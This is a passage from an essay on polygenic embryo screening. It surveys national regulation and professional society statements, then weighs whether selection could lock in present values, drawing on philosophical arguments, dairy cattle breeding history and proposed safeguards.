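French law is stricter about evidence. A doctor at an approved prenatal diagnosis center must certify that the couple will probably have a child with an especially grave, currently incurable genetic disease. The laboratory must also have identified the responsible variant in a parent or, for some late-onset diseases, in a grandparent. A polygenic score can't meet that condition, because no single variant is responsible. Parliament also declined to legalize PGT-A when it revised the bioethics law in 2021. In September 2025 a French parliamentary delegation visited the HFEA to compare the two systems for a possible update to French law.

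### Doctors as gatekeepers in Japan and Australia

Japan has no statute on embryo testing. Since 1998 the Japan Society of Obstetrics and Gynecology has required its members to obtain approval before testing embryos for a hereditary disease. For years it counted a disease as serious only if it would threaten life or severely limit daily life before adulthood. That age limit would have excluded nearly everything in a polygenic report. In 2022 the society began to allow exceptions.

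The society's main penalty is expulsion. In 2004 it expelled a Kobe doctor who had tested embryos without approval, in some cases to choose their sex. Because the society is a private body, he kept his medical license and went on testing.

Haining and colleagues explain that Australian clinics must follow the guidelines of the National Health and Medical Research Council to keep the accreditation they need. Clinicians may select against conditions that would "severely limit the quality of life" of the child, and may not select in favor of a genetic condition. The council gives clinicians factors to consider, such as evidence about the condition and the parents' worries about coping, but does not list the conditions that qualify. Some states also have their own laws.

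This lets practice change as treatments improve, without a review of 2,000 entries, but it also means two clinics in the same city can reach different answers. Munday and Savulescu point out that nobody has settled how such rules apply to a disease that begins late in life or only in certain environments. A clinician would struggle to argue that a few extra percentage points of diabetes risk severely limit a child's quality of life, but a case in which a parent has schizophrenia would be harder to decide.

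### What the professional societies advise

Professional societies in the United States and Europe have advised strongly against polygenic embryo screening. The fullest recent statement is *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), from the ethics and practice committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM). The committees conclude that clinics should not offer the screening to patients and that researchers should use it only in studies supervised by an institutional review board, which protects human subjects. They decline to discuss selection for traits such as height or intelligence because they say it lies outside reproductive medicine.

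Much of their case is about gaps in the evidence, such as the lack of long-term results and the poorer predictions for people without European ancestry. They also warn that relative risks mislead patients. In their example, a 35% relative reduction in the risk of type 1 diabetes is an absolute reduction of only 0.12 percentage points.

Other worries are about families, including extra IVF cycles and rejected embryos. If parents use their embryos in order of predicted health, the younger children may grow up as the ones who ranked lower. The committees also fear that testing for some diseases and not others ranks illnesses by how much they matter.

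The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) reached the same practical conclusion earlier, in a statement approved in 2023 and published in 2024. In *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection*, Grebe, Khushf and colleagues (2023) set aside social and ethical questions and ask whether the test would help a patient. Their main example is coronary artery disease, for which they consider the score one of the best available. More than half of people with scores in the top tenth are never diagnosed with the disease, while 16% of those in the bottom tenth are diagnosed.

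The geneticists also warn that an embryo can have a low polygenic score for a disease and still carry a single variant that causes it. They want single-gene testing to accompany any polygenic screening that eventually proves useful, because parents who saw only the score would be falsely reassured.

The European Society of Human Genetics went further in 2022 and called the practice unproven and unethical in the title of its statement. Its reasons included the lack of clinical research on whether the screening works in embryos and the need for public debate about which kinds of selection are acceptable. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology endorsed this position.

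Critics reply that professional caution often lasts too long. The article disputing Thompson's view of data rights notes that ASRM considered egg freezing experimental until 2012, and that British patients had nearly 7,000 egg-freezing cycles in 2023. The HFEA's scientific committee gave PGT-A its worst rating in 2019 but by 2023 rated it favorably for reducing miscarriage. These examples help the critics' case less than they seem to, because doctors can learn within a year or two whether a frozen egg leads to a baby or a tested embryo miscarries, whereas a diabetes score takes half a century to check.

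The article from Avenues adds that all of IVF is probabilistic, since only about a third of cycles lead to a birth. That is true, but clinics get that figure by counting births, and nobody has made a similar count of diabetes cases prevented by embryo selection.

ASRM's statement has weaknesses. The committees write that polygenic scores account for only 5–10% of clinical variation, while the best type 2 diabetes scores now explain more than 20% of liability. They also call for research, but since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos or knowingly puts them at risk. Federal grants can pay for surveys and simulations, but much of the work on embryos will depend on private money, often from companies that sell the tests.

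The American Society for Reproductive Medicine treats traits inconsistently. It excludes selection for height from reproductive medicine, but its ethics committee lets each clinic decide whether patients may choose an embryo's sex, which is usually not a medical choice either. Refusing to discuss height and IQ also leaves doctors with little guidance when a patient brings a report that predicts both.

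### Parents and the market in the United States

Both American statements are advisory, and the ACMG describes compliance with its own as "completely voluntary". No federal law limits which conditions or traits a clinic may test for. Haining and colleagues found no federal agency responsible for the practice, apart from general consumer protection. A 1992 law requires clinics to report their pregnancy success rates to the government, but it doesn't regulate how they choose embryos.

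Federal rules for medical laboratories mainly cover the quality of the work, such as staff training and whether a machine reads DNA correctly. A laboratory can meet these rules without showing that its diabetes score predicts diabetes in siblings.

The FDA came close to asking for such evidence. Most genetic tests are laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs instead of selling as a kit. The FDA had long claimed authority over these tests but generally chose not to use it. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in oversight. Laboratory groups sued, a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA formally withdrew it that September.

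As a result, Alife had to supply trial data when it sought FDA clearance for its image-scoring software, while other companies sell DNA-based rankings of the same embryos without that review. This difference may not last, because the Texas ruling concerned services performed by laboratories, and a company that only runs a program on a patient's data file looks more like a software maker.

US state laws cover parts of embryo selection. New York reviews many laboratory-developed tests before laboratories may use them on samples from the state. Louisiana forbids the intentional destruction of a viable IVF embryo, so parents there may rank their embryos but not discard the lowest-ranked. Several states have passed laws banning abortions sought because of a Down syndrome diagnosis. Those laws apply to pregnancies, so they don't stop parents from passing over an embryo with the extra chromosome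 that causes the syndrome.

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers and health insurers, but not life insurers, from using people's genetic information against them. For patients having IVF, that information includes the genetic information of any embryo they legally hold. American law therefore treats an embryo's genome as the patient's information for these purposes. This is one answer to the question in the British data dispute, though it wouldn't bind a British court.

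In October 2024, patients filed class actions against several sellers of PGT-A, accusing them of misleading customers about the test's accuracy and benefits. Those cases are about counting chromosomes, but patients could bring the same kind of consumer-fraud claim against a company that oversold a polygenic score. That claim would be harder to prove, because a PGT-A patient can point to a failed transfer soon after paying for the test, while the buyer of a heart disease score would have no injury to show for decades. A suit would probably have to claim that the patient would not have paid for the score if the advertising had been accurate.

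Advertising rules are therefore the most immediate check. In September 2026, the National Advertising Division recommended that Nucleus drop or change several claims, but it had no power to compel the company. If an advertiser refuses, the division can refer the matter to the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court for deceptive advertising. Even a successful case would change only what a company may claim, so Nucleus could still sell an IQ prediction if it described the accuracy honestly.

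### Proposed rules

Munday and Savulescu compare three models of regulation. Under a disease model, as in Britain, parents may select only against certain diseases. Under a libertarian model, as in the United States, they may select for anything. Munday and Savulescu's own welfarist model would permit a test if it predicted a large enough difference in how well the child's life would go, whether or not the difference was medical.

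They argue that the disease model works poorly for continuous traits, because a cutoff at an IQ of 70 treats people at 69 and 71 differently. Under their model, regulators might allow parents to avoid a predicted IQ below 85 if research showed that people with IQs in that range face serious obstacles. They suggest the chance of finishing high school as a possible guide, since it is at least somewhat connected to how people's lives go.

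Unlike a libertarian model, theirs would also rule out selecting against low IQ if it reduced well-being only because of social arrangements that could be changed. But someone would have to decide which arrangements can be changed. A regulator would also need an official view of the good life, and people who disagree about how severe deafness is are unlikely to agree on one. Haining and colleagues, who include Savulescu, concede that an objective measure and a threshold would be hard to produce.

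If a law let parents reject only embryos above some high level of risk, polygenic screening would lose most of its calculated benefit. Lawmakers who wanted that benefit would do better to use a threshold to decide which diseases qualify, then let parents rank all their embryos by their risk of those diseases.

Under a proposal that Haining and colleagues attribute to Chin and others, parents could use scores only for diseases diagnosed in themselves or their own parents, with proof. This rule would resemble the British requirement of a particular risk. It would shorten the list of results that parents have to weigh and direct screening toward families who tend to gain more in absolute terms. It would also exclude couples with high scores but no diagnosed relatives, while a large share of the population would still qualify through common diseases such as hypertension.

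Haining and colleagues also propose that lawmakers consider people already having IVF separately from those who would start it just for the scores, because the second group takes on the risks of the whole treatment. They don't endorse any one system, but they suggest that an information service independent of clinics could explain the results and that regular compulsory reviews could keep the rules up to date. Independent advice seems the easiest of these ideas to adopt, since it would help patients under almost any rule about which traits are allowed.

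### National rules and foreign companies

All these limits depend on testing and selection happening in the same place. But a clinic can send an embryo's data abroad in minutes while the embryo stays frozen, and the patient needs only a score in return. Countries differ in how many embryos have data that could be sent. Britain lets clinics run PGT-A without a family history, so thousands of embryos may have files that a foreign company could score. France doesn't allow PGT-A in ordinary care, and Germany restricts all embryo testing. As a result, far fewer embryos in those countries have any data to send. A ban on polygenic screening is easier to maintain where clinics do little other genetic testing.

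Regulators could ask laboratories to report only the chromosome count and delete the rest of the data. HFEA board members heard in 2025 that testing companies could filter their results for British clinics but chose not to. However, patients sometimes have good reasons to want the raw data, such as checking a doubtful result or looking for a disease variant just found in a relative. Deletion would also not affect couples who have their whole treatment abroad, which Thompson accepts is legal.

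Travel and data transfers also favor people with money. The Avenues article criticizes a two-tier system in which wealthier patients buy scores overseas and some of them get poor advice. Legalization would give those patients access to counseling but would not by itself make screening affordable for others, since nearly three quarters of British fertility treatment is privately funded.

A British couple who send their embryos' genetic data to an American company rely on that company's judgment of what is worth avoiding. In Britain, a committee of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) hears from a patients' charity before it adds a disease to the list of conditions that clinics may test embryos for. The American company can add height or IQ to its report without asking anyone in Britain. A British doctor who is not allowed to discuss the report could still thaw the embryo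 it ranked first.

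## How selection could lock in present values

A company that predicts IQ today could stop next year, and Parliament could rewrite the list of permitted embryo tests. Such corrections depend on later people being able to recognize a mistake and act on it. The philosopher William MacAskill worries about a future in which they no longer can. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he defines value lock-in as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, last for an extremely long time. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, illustrate the danger by noting that slavery would still exist if the dominant values of the eighteenth century had become permanent.

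MacAskill has since become less attached to the term "lock-in". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he explains that it suggests a state nobody could leave, whereas in some central cases the people in power could change course but never would. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might ever adopt shrinks sharply. This makes lock-in a matter of degree. Most of his essay concerns advanced AI that could enforce fixed rules indefinitely, but he also thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences.

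### Influence, genetic loss and lock-in

A couple who choose their daughter's school and religion influence her values, but she can argue with them, move away and raise her own children differently. Choosing her from among five embryos is the same kind of influence, unless it narrows what she and her children can decide.

Losing genetic variation is a separate problem from locking in values. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average inbreeding coefficient in North American Holstein cattle, the share of an animal's DNA that is identical on both copies because its parents were related, rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. In the middle of that period, the US government revised its official breeding goals, so breeders could still change what they selected for even as the herd lost variation. Conversely, a country could keep every genetic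 variant in its human population and still treat one list of defects as beyond question.

### How far selection can move a population

The change in a population's average over one generation is the share of births selected multiplied by the gain per selected birth. In the earlier example, choosing by a cognitive score among five potential births gained about 4.3 IQ points. If every IVF birth in the United States, roughly 3% of all births, came from such a choice, the national average would rise by about 0.13 points (0.03 × 4.3). If half of all transfers failed, it would rise by less than 0.08 points. Actual use is far below 3%, since even the companies put the total so far at a few hundred births at most.

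The table shows what would change the result. The last column gives the number of generations needed to raise average IQ by 15 points, or one standard deviation.

| Share of births selected | Potential births per couple | Rise per generation | Generations for 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 0.13 | 115 |
| 3% | 100 | 0.28 | 53 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.2 | 7 |
| 50% | 100 | 4.7 | 3 |
| 100% | 100 | 9.4 | Fewer than 2 |

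Gains add up because selected people pass their variants on to their children. But the last column also assumes that every generation wants the same thing, that the score stays equally accurate, and that selected people have as many children as others. If 3% of births involved selection among five embryos, parents would have to agree on what to select for about 3,500 years. Raising the share of births from 3% to half multiplies the gain by almost 17, while raising the number of embryos from 5 to 100 only about doubles it.

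Making eggs from other body cells, such as skin cells, could raise both numbers. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made this way. If doctors could do the same for people, a woman would need no hormone injections or egg retrieval, and a couple could have hundreds of embryos. Laboratories might even make new eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos and select again, with nobody born in between. Several generations of selection could then take a few years instead of a century or more. The method is not yet available to patients, and the slow rows of the table apply only if it stays unavailable.

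A small group can also change a lot without moving the average much. If the selected 3% had children only with one another and used the same score for five generations, they would be about 21 points ahead of everyone else, while the national average would have risen by less than one point. No real group is that closed, but a wealthy minority could come much closer than a whole country could, and its members might have unusual influence over which values prevail.

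### One index for many families

An index would lock in present values only if many couples used the same one, kept its default weights, and continued to do both after the judgments behind it had become outdated. The first two conditions are plausible, because rival companies train their scores on much the same databases and few patients want to set twenty weights. The third is harder to meet, since a company can replace an index quickly.

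Uniform choices could do harm even without lock-in. *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket* (Gyngell and Douglas, 2014) describes a variant that protects against malaria but makes people more susceptible to HIV. Suppose 3% of a population gets malaria and 5% gets HIV. Each couple would do best to choose protection against HIV, but if every couple did so, malaria epidemics could become much more severe. A mixed population would be safer, but no couple could create one alone.

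They also apply the argument to how people think. Groups whose members think in different ways tend to solve complex problems better, and some research links a tendency to depression with stronger analytic skills. If all parents selected for cheerful, outgoing children, society might lose people who notice what others miss. That loss would make lock-in more likely, because a society needs critics to discover that its values are wrong.

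Choosing by the index that Widen and colleagues tested lowered the rate of depression by about 12% among unrelated people, and the effect would be smaller among siblings. If 3% of births involved such a choice, a country would have at most 0.4% fewer cases of depression. There is also little evidence that depressed people contribute something distinctive, and we would need a great deal to justify asking parents to accept a higher risk of depression for the sake of everyone else. The diversity argument is therefore a poor reason to worry about present use, though it is a reason to watch for near-universal use of one index.

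### Competition that no family can leave

Some advantages depend on having more of a trait than other people do. Tall men earn more and find partners more easily, but if every boy grew 5 centimeters taller, none would gain an advantage, and everyone would need more food and larger cars and doorways. Gyngell and Douglas explain why parents might select for height anyway. If other couples select, a child whose parents don't will be relatively short, and if other couples don't, a selected child will be relatively tall. Each couple therefore does better by selecting, but if they all select, everyone is worse off. The philosopher Peter Singer has compared this kind of competition to the evolution of the peacock's tail.

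A race like this could keep people acting on a value after they had stopped believing in it. Parents might all come to think that tallness is pointless and still select for it, because any who stopped alone would put their child at a disadvantage. But the race would need most couples to have access to selection, and the advantage of height would have to outweigh whatever else they could select for. Choosing the embryo with the highest predicted height out of five adds about 2.5 centimeters, and a couple who do this give up most of their chance to select for lower disease risk. Gyngell and Douglas also note that height seems to improve well-being independently only in men, and that extreme height brings heart problems and makes it harder to find a partner. The race would therefore probably end by itself at some point.

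Intelligence is a harder case because it is only partly positional. An extra IQ point may help one applicant beat another to a university place, but a more able population might also produce better medicine, which would benefit people outside that competition. Parents could therefore have good reasons to keep selecting for it even if the competitive gains canceled out.

Robert Sparrow described another kind of race in a 2019 article on gene editing. He argued that if enhancements keep improving, each year's children will be outclassed by those born a few years later, becoming "yesterday's child". Better polygenic scores could have a milder version of this effect. The standard in Sparrow's scenario keeps changing, which is the opposite of lock-in, but parents still have little control over its direction.

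### Norms and missing voices

Social norms can preserve present judgments about defect without changing anyone's genes. If relatives, doctors and insurers came to expect responsible parents to test, refusing would look negligent, and parents who disagreed with the list of conditions might accept testing anyway. In many American states, parents can already sue a doctor whose failure to offer a prenatal test or report its result led to the birth of a child with a serious condition. That gives doctors a reason to offer more tests, and patients may take the offer as advice.

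Such a norm could spread only if the test were cheap and most parents could use it, and neither is true of polygenic embryo screening. About 97% of American babies are conceived without IVF, so a couple who don't rank embryos are doing what nearly everyone does. The pressure could build much sooner among IVF patients, since most Americans say they would use the screening if they were having IVF. The accuracy of the scores might hardly affect this pressure, because a norm depends on what people think a test can do.

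Selection could also remove the people best placed to challenge a judgment. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder, after gay activists had disrupted its meetings and gay psychiatrists had argued their case. If psychiatrists had drawn up a list of conditions to avoid in embryos in 1960, homosexuality would probably have been on it, and an effective test would have reduced the number of people who could object. The same applies to the disabled activists who developed the social model of disability. The loss of doctors, company and public support is a separate concern, which a government that still cared could put right. But if nobody remained to explain what was wrong with the list, the government might never learn of the mistake.

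Selection could lock in present values only if a test works well and most parents use it. Prenatal screening for Down syndrome in Iceland comes close. Most pregnant women there take the test, nearly all who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy, and only a few children with the syndrome are born each year. Polygenic scores are far less effective, as the earlier calculation for schizophrenia shows. The concern therefore applies mainly to conditions with one identifiable cause, such as Down syndrome, achondroplasia and inherited deafness, which clinics could detect long before anyone sold a polygenic score.

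### Old data and new people

Polygenic scores also reflect past conditions. For example, the weights in a score for educational attainment partly reflect which children stayed in school in the mid-twentieth century. If those schools rewarded obedience more than curiosity, parents who use the score today may be selecting for obedience without knowing it. Ishii adds that climate change and dependence on digital technology could alter how traits develop in people born now. Outdated data would preserve old values only if companies stopped retraining their scores and customers didn't notice. Companies have so far replaced their scores every year or two, so this is the easiest of the problems to correct for future children, but new scores can't undo selections already made with old ones.

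Selection could lock in present values most directly by favoring traits that affect what later people value. MacAskill considers this possibility in his essay for Forethought, where he recalls the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones take their place. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on each generation forming its views without too much control from the last. Parents who could choose their children's preferences might end that process, even without a dictator.

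Selecting embryos for other traits could affect children's political or moral views, although no company in this market sells a score for those views. Tobias Edwards and colleagues compared siblings in just over 300 families and reported in 2024 that those with higher polygenic scores for cognitive performance and education tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. If that finding holds up, couples who select for IQ are also selecting, very slightly, for these political views.

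At present accuracy, selection would have a tiny effect on a population's moral attitudes. Suppose a score explained 2% of the variation in some moral attitude among siblings (an invented figure). The highest-scoring of five embryos would then differ from the batch average by about 0.12 standard deviations in that attitude. If 3% of births were selected this way, the population would move by about 0.004 standard deviations in a generation, far less than attitudes often move in a year for other reasons.

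The effect depends on which traits are selected, as well as how much they change. Selecting for obedience or contentment might make a population less likely to question the values it inherited, while selecting for intelligence or openness might make it question them more. Persson and Savulescu argue that humanity needs moral enhancement, including by biological means, because people are too partial to themselves and those close to them to look after the distant future. They may be right about partiality, but a generation that made its descendants less partial would be acting on its own view of morality. Its descendants' approval would be little evidence that this view was correct, because the enhancement was partly meant to produce that approval.

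### What happened when farmers used an index

Dairy farmers have selected animals with a published index for more than fifty years. The index is a weighted sum like a health index for embryos, but it estimates how much extra lifetime profit a bull's average daughter will bring. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2025) lists the weights of every version. The first, from 1971, included only milk volume (52%) and fat (48%).

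U.S. farmers selected Holstein cows for milk, and *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that a cow's annual yield rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. But the cows of 2004 also took about 30 days longer to conceive. The University of Minnesota had kept a group of cows unselected since 1964, under the same conditions as a selected group. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected group, so changes in farming can't explain the differences.

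USDA's dairy breeding index gave fertility no weight before 2003, and variants that increase milk yield tend to reduce fertility. VanRaden (2004), in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, thinks an index that included fertility might have reduced or prevented the decline in fertility. USDA gave it 7% of the weight in 2003 and 11% in 2010. Pregnancy rates have improved since about 2000, though *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes much of this to better herd management. *Lifetime Merit Indexes*, a timeline from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, shows further additions for calving, survival, disease resistance and feed efficiency.

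Breeders have even reversed some of their goals. For decades they preferred large cows, partly because judges at cattle shows did. Then researchers found that the extra feed a large cow needs costs more than her size brings in. The index has penalized size since 2000, and the weighting against it has grown from 4% to 11%.

American breeders could also have learned from Norway, which had included fertility in its index since 1972, according to *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that fertility stayed fairly steady in the Norwegian Red breed between 1985 and 2005, while it declined in much of the world. The American error lasted for three decades after Norway adopted a remedy.

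The cattle-breeding record is good evidence that optimizing for an objective can cause harm nobody chose, and that people can later correct it. It is weaker evidence of how much harm to expect in humans. One bull can have thousands of daughters, while each human couple chooses only among their own embryos. The decline in cattle fertility also took 40 years, or about eight generations, and eight human generations would take about 240 years.

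Correction was easier for farmers than it would be for parents, for at least two reasons. First, a dairy farmer sees a bull's daughters give milk within a few years, but parents who select against diabetes may not live to see the result. The breeder Jay Lush wrote in 1960 that choosing animals by the prices of 10 or 20 years later would "require prophetic ability of a high order", and parents have to guess 60 years ahead. Second, the people who revised the dairy index had not been selected by it, but if parents selected for traits that affect judgment, the people assessing the old weights would partly be a product of those weights.

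Revisions to the USDA index also served only some interests. USDA states that animal welfare may be a goal of society but gets no monetary value in the index. Fertility and health were added because infertile and sick cows cost farmers money. Companies that revise a health index to suit paying customers could similarly improve it for fifty years while ignoring people who were never customers.

Repeated selection may create conflicts between goals too. The geneticist Douglas Falconer pointed out in 1960 that selection on an index first uses up the variants that help every trait in it, leaving those that help one trait and harm another. Widen and colleagues found few such conflicts among 20 human diseases, but they studied a population that had not undergone embryo selection, so the finding might not hold after many generations of its heavy use.

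### Whether later people could change course

Defenders of reproductive liberty reply that parents want different things. Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, imagined a "genetic supermarket" in 1974 and thought its great virtue was that it needed "no centralized decision" about the future of humanity. Some of the choices described earlier support the claim that parents differ, since one couple cared most about a long life and another wanted a deaf child.

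Sparrow's argument about clones of the best possible embryo challenges this reply. If parents ought to choose the child expected to fare best, and experts can say which child that is, then parents in similar circumstances ought to choose alike. A defender of choice can answer that no such expert ranking exists, but would then give up part of the case for telling parents to choose by expected well-being. In practice, parents will probably agree about schizophrenia and disagree about height. Disagreement over traits such as height is reassuring, but parents who agree about a disease may do so for good reasons or because they all saw the same default.

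Common variants would also survive almost any plausible amount of selection. Suppose a score uses 10,000 variants with equal effects, each present on half of all chromosomes. If every couple in a country chose the highest-scoring of five possible births, each favored variant would become only about 0.3 percentage points more common in a generation. If 3% of births were selected this way, the change would be about 0.01 points. Making the disfavored variants rare would take hundreds of generations of universal selection, so a later generation that disagreed could select in the other direction. A single variant with a large effect, such as APOE ε4, would become rare much faster. Selection within families would not cause the inbreeding found in Holsteins, because as many couples would have children as before.

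The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with the selected person than with populations. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he argued that a teenager can look back critically on her upbringing and free herself from her parents' expectations, but she cannot do the same with a decision they made about her genes. She may then find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her life. He also argued that she and her parents are no longer equals, because she cannot reverse their decision or make a similar one about them. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, where parents can presume the child would agree.

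Defenders of choice reply that nobody picks their own genome, and that a girl chosen from five embryos has genes that chance produced. If her parents had chosen differently, she would not exist. These points weaken Habermas's objection to selection more than his objection to editing, but they don't remove it. A girl who knows her parents chose her for a high predicted IQ has to live with that expectation, even if the score was barely accurate. But this is a complaint about her relationship with her parents. It doesn't show that her generation is bound by the values of her parents' generation, because she can refuse to select her own children or select them for something else.

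Forbidding selection can also entrench values, as with the British ban on choosing a deaf embryo. Parliament set the permitted purposes of embryo testing in 2008, and they still limit what couples may do in 2026, though the tests have changed greatly. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly that any central authority strong enough to stop values from converging through competition could also lock them in, and would probably do so faster.

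Leaving the order of embryo transfer to chance is different from banning a particular choice. More children will develop diseases that selection might have avoided. But chance doesn't push each generation further in the same direction, so it can't lock in present values as a shared preference could.

The philosopher John Harris argues that governments may restrict reproductive technology only to prevent harms that are "real and present, not future and speculative". Gyngell and Douglas object that the state may surely stop parents from giving a child a poison that kills in 1% of cases, or one that acts only years later. They conclude that preventing collective harm could in principle justify limits on selection, but admit that strong enough evidence may never appear. They side with the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who proposed a regulated market in which the state has no plan for the gene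 pool but can forbid choices that damage the public interest.

Given current estimates, Harris's case against bans meant only to prevent lock-in is stronger than the case for them. Even if every American IVF patient selected for IQ, which is unlikely, the population average would shift by 0.13 IQ points, a change too small and too easy to reverse to justify a ban. His standard is a much weaker objection to safeguards that don't restrict parents' choices.

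### Safeguards

MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which a society has to lock in some institutions, such as tolerance and free debate, to keep the rest of its values open. He would rather remove the risk of lock-in than lock in good values, according to a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a critical blog post. For embryo selection, his view favors rules that make rankings easy to challenge, rather than an official list of the right traits.

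Several competing indices would help if they differed substantially. The USDA publishes four, for different kinds of farm. An extra pound of protein is worth $4.73 in the index for cheese producers and nothing in the one for drinking milk, and fertility has almost three times as much weight in the index for grazing herds as in the standard one. But all four use the same traits and data, and butterfat has 30–32% of the emphasis in each. Norway's index was a better check on America's because a separate organization with different priorities designed it. By that standard, four embryo companies that train on the same biobank and compete for the same wealthy customers provide less variety than four independent sources would. An index from a patients' group or a public university would add more variety than one from a fifth company.

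Publishing the weights is easier and probably more useful. USDA publishes each weight with the prices and assumptions behind it, so a farmer who expects feed to become more expensive can recalculate the ranking. Parents and critics could do the same with a health index if companies disclosed the diseases included, the weight of each and the date of the underlying data. Even a company that keeps its prediction methods secret, as Herasight does for cognitive ability, could publish its disease weights, which contain the value judgments.

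Regular revision matters as much as disclosure. USDA has changed its main index nine times since 1994, whereas the HFEA promised to review serious conditions every five years but let the interval slip to eight. A simple remedy would be for an index to expire after five years unless its makers justified the weights again, so that it could not become permanent through neglect. But revision doesn't guarantee a better index, and VanRaden warns that selecting in the right direction matters more than selecting accurately or fast.

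Disabled people could help to set the weights, as they already help to decide which couples may test embryos in Germany. They have no such role in private indexes, where companies and customers choose the weights. They would bring firsthand knowledge that the surveys behind disability weights mostly lack. Their involvement would also help to correct a mistaken list, which becomes harder as selection leaves fewer people with the listed conditions to object. But disabled people disagree with one another about screening, so a single representative can't speak for all of them. The makers of an index should consult people with each condition it includes and publish their disagreements along with the weights.

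People with a condition should probably have a strong say in how a selection index weights it, but not a veto. A veto would let them remove the condition from every index, deciding for parents who may have nursed a relative with the same illness. But a company could ignore them if they could only comment after it had chosen its weights. One workable rule would require a company to publish their proposed weights beside its own and show each couple whether the two sets rank a different embryo first.

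Another safeguard would be to compare selected children with unselected ones. Researchers could tell what selection had done to the Minnesota cows because they had kept some animals unselected. A similar comparison is possible in humans for now because nearly all births are unselected, although families who use IVF differ from other families in many ways. If most parents selected, the comparison would become much less useful, at the same time as errors in an index would do the most harm. Governments that want to detect such errors would have to start following selected children, with their parents' consent, while selection is still rare.
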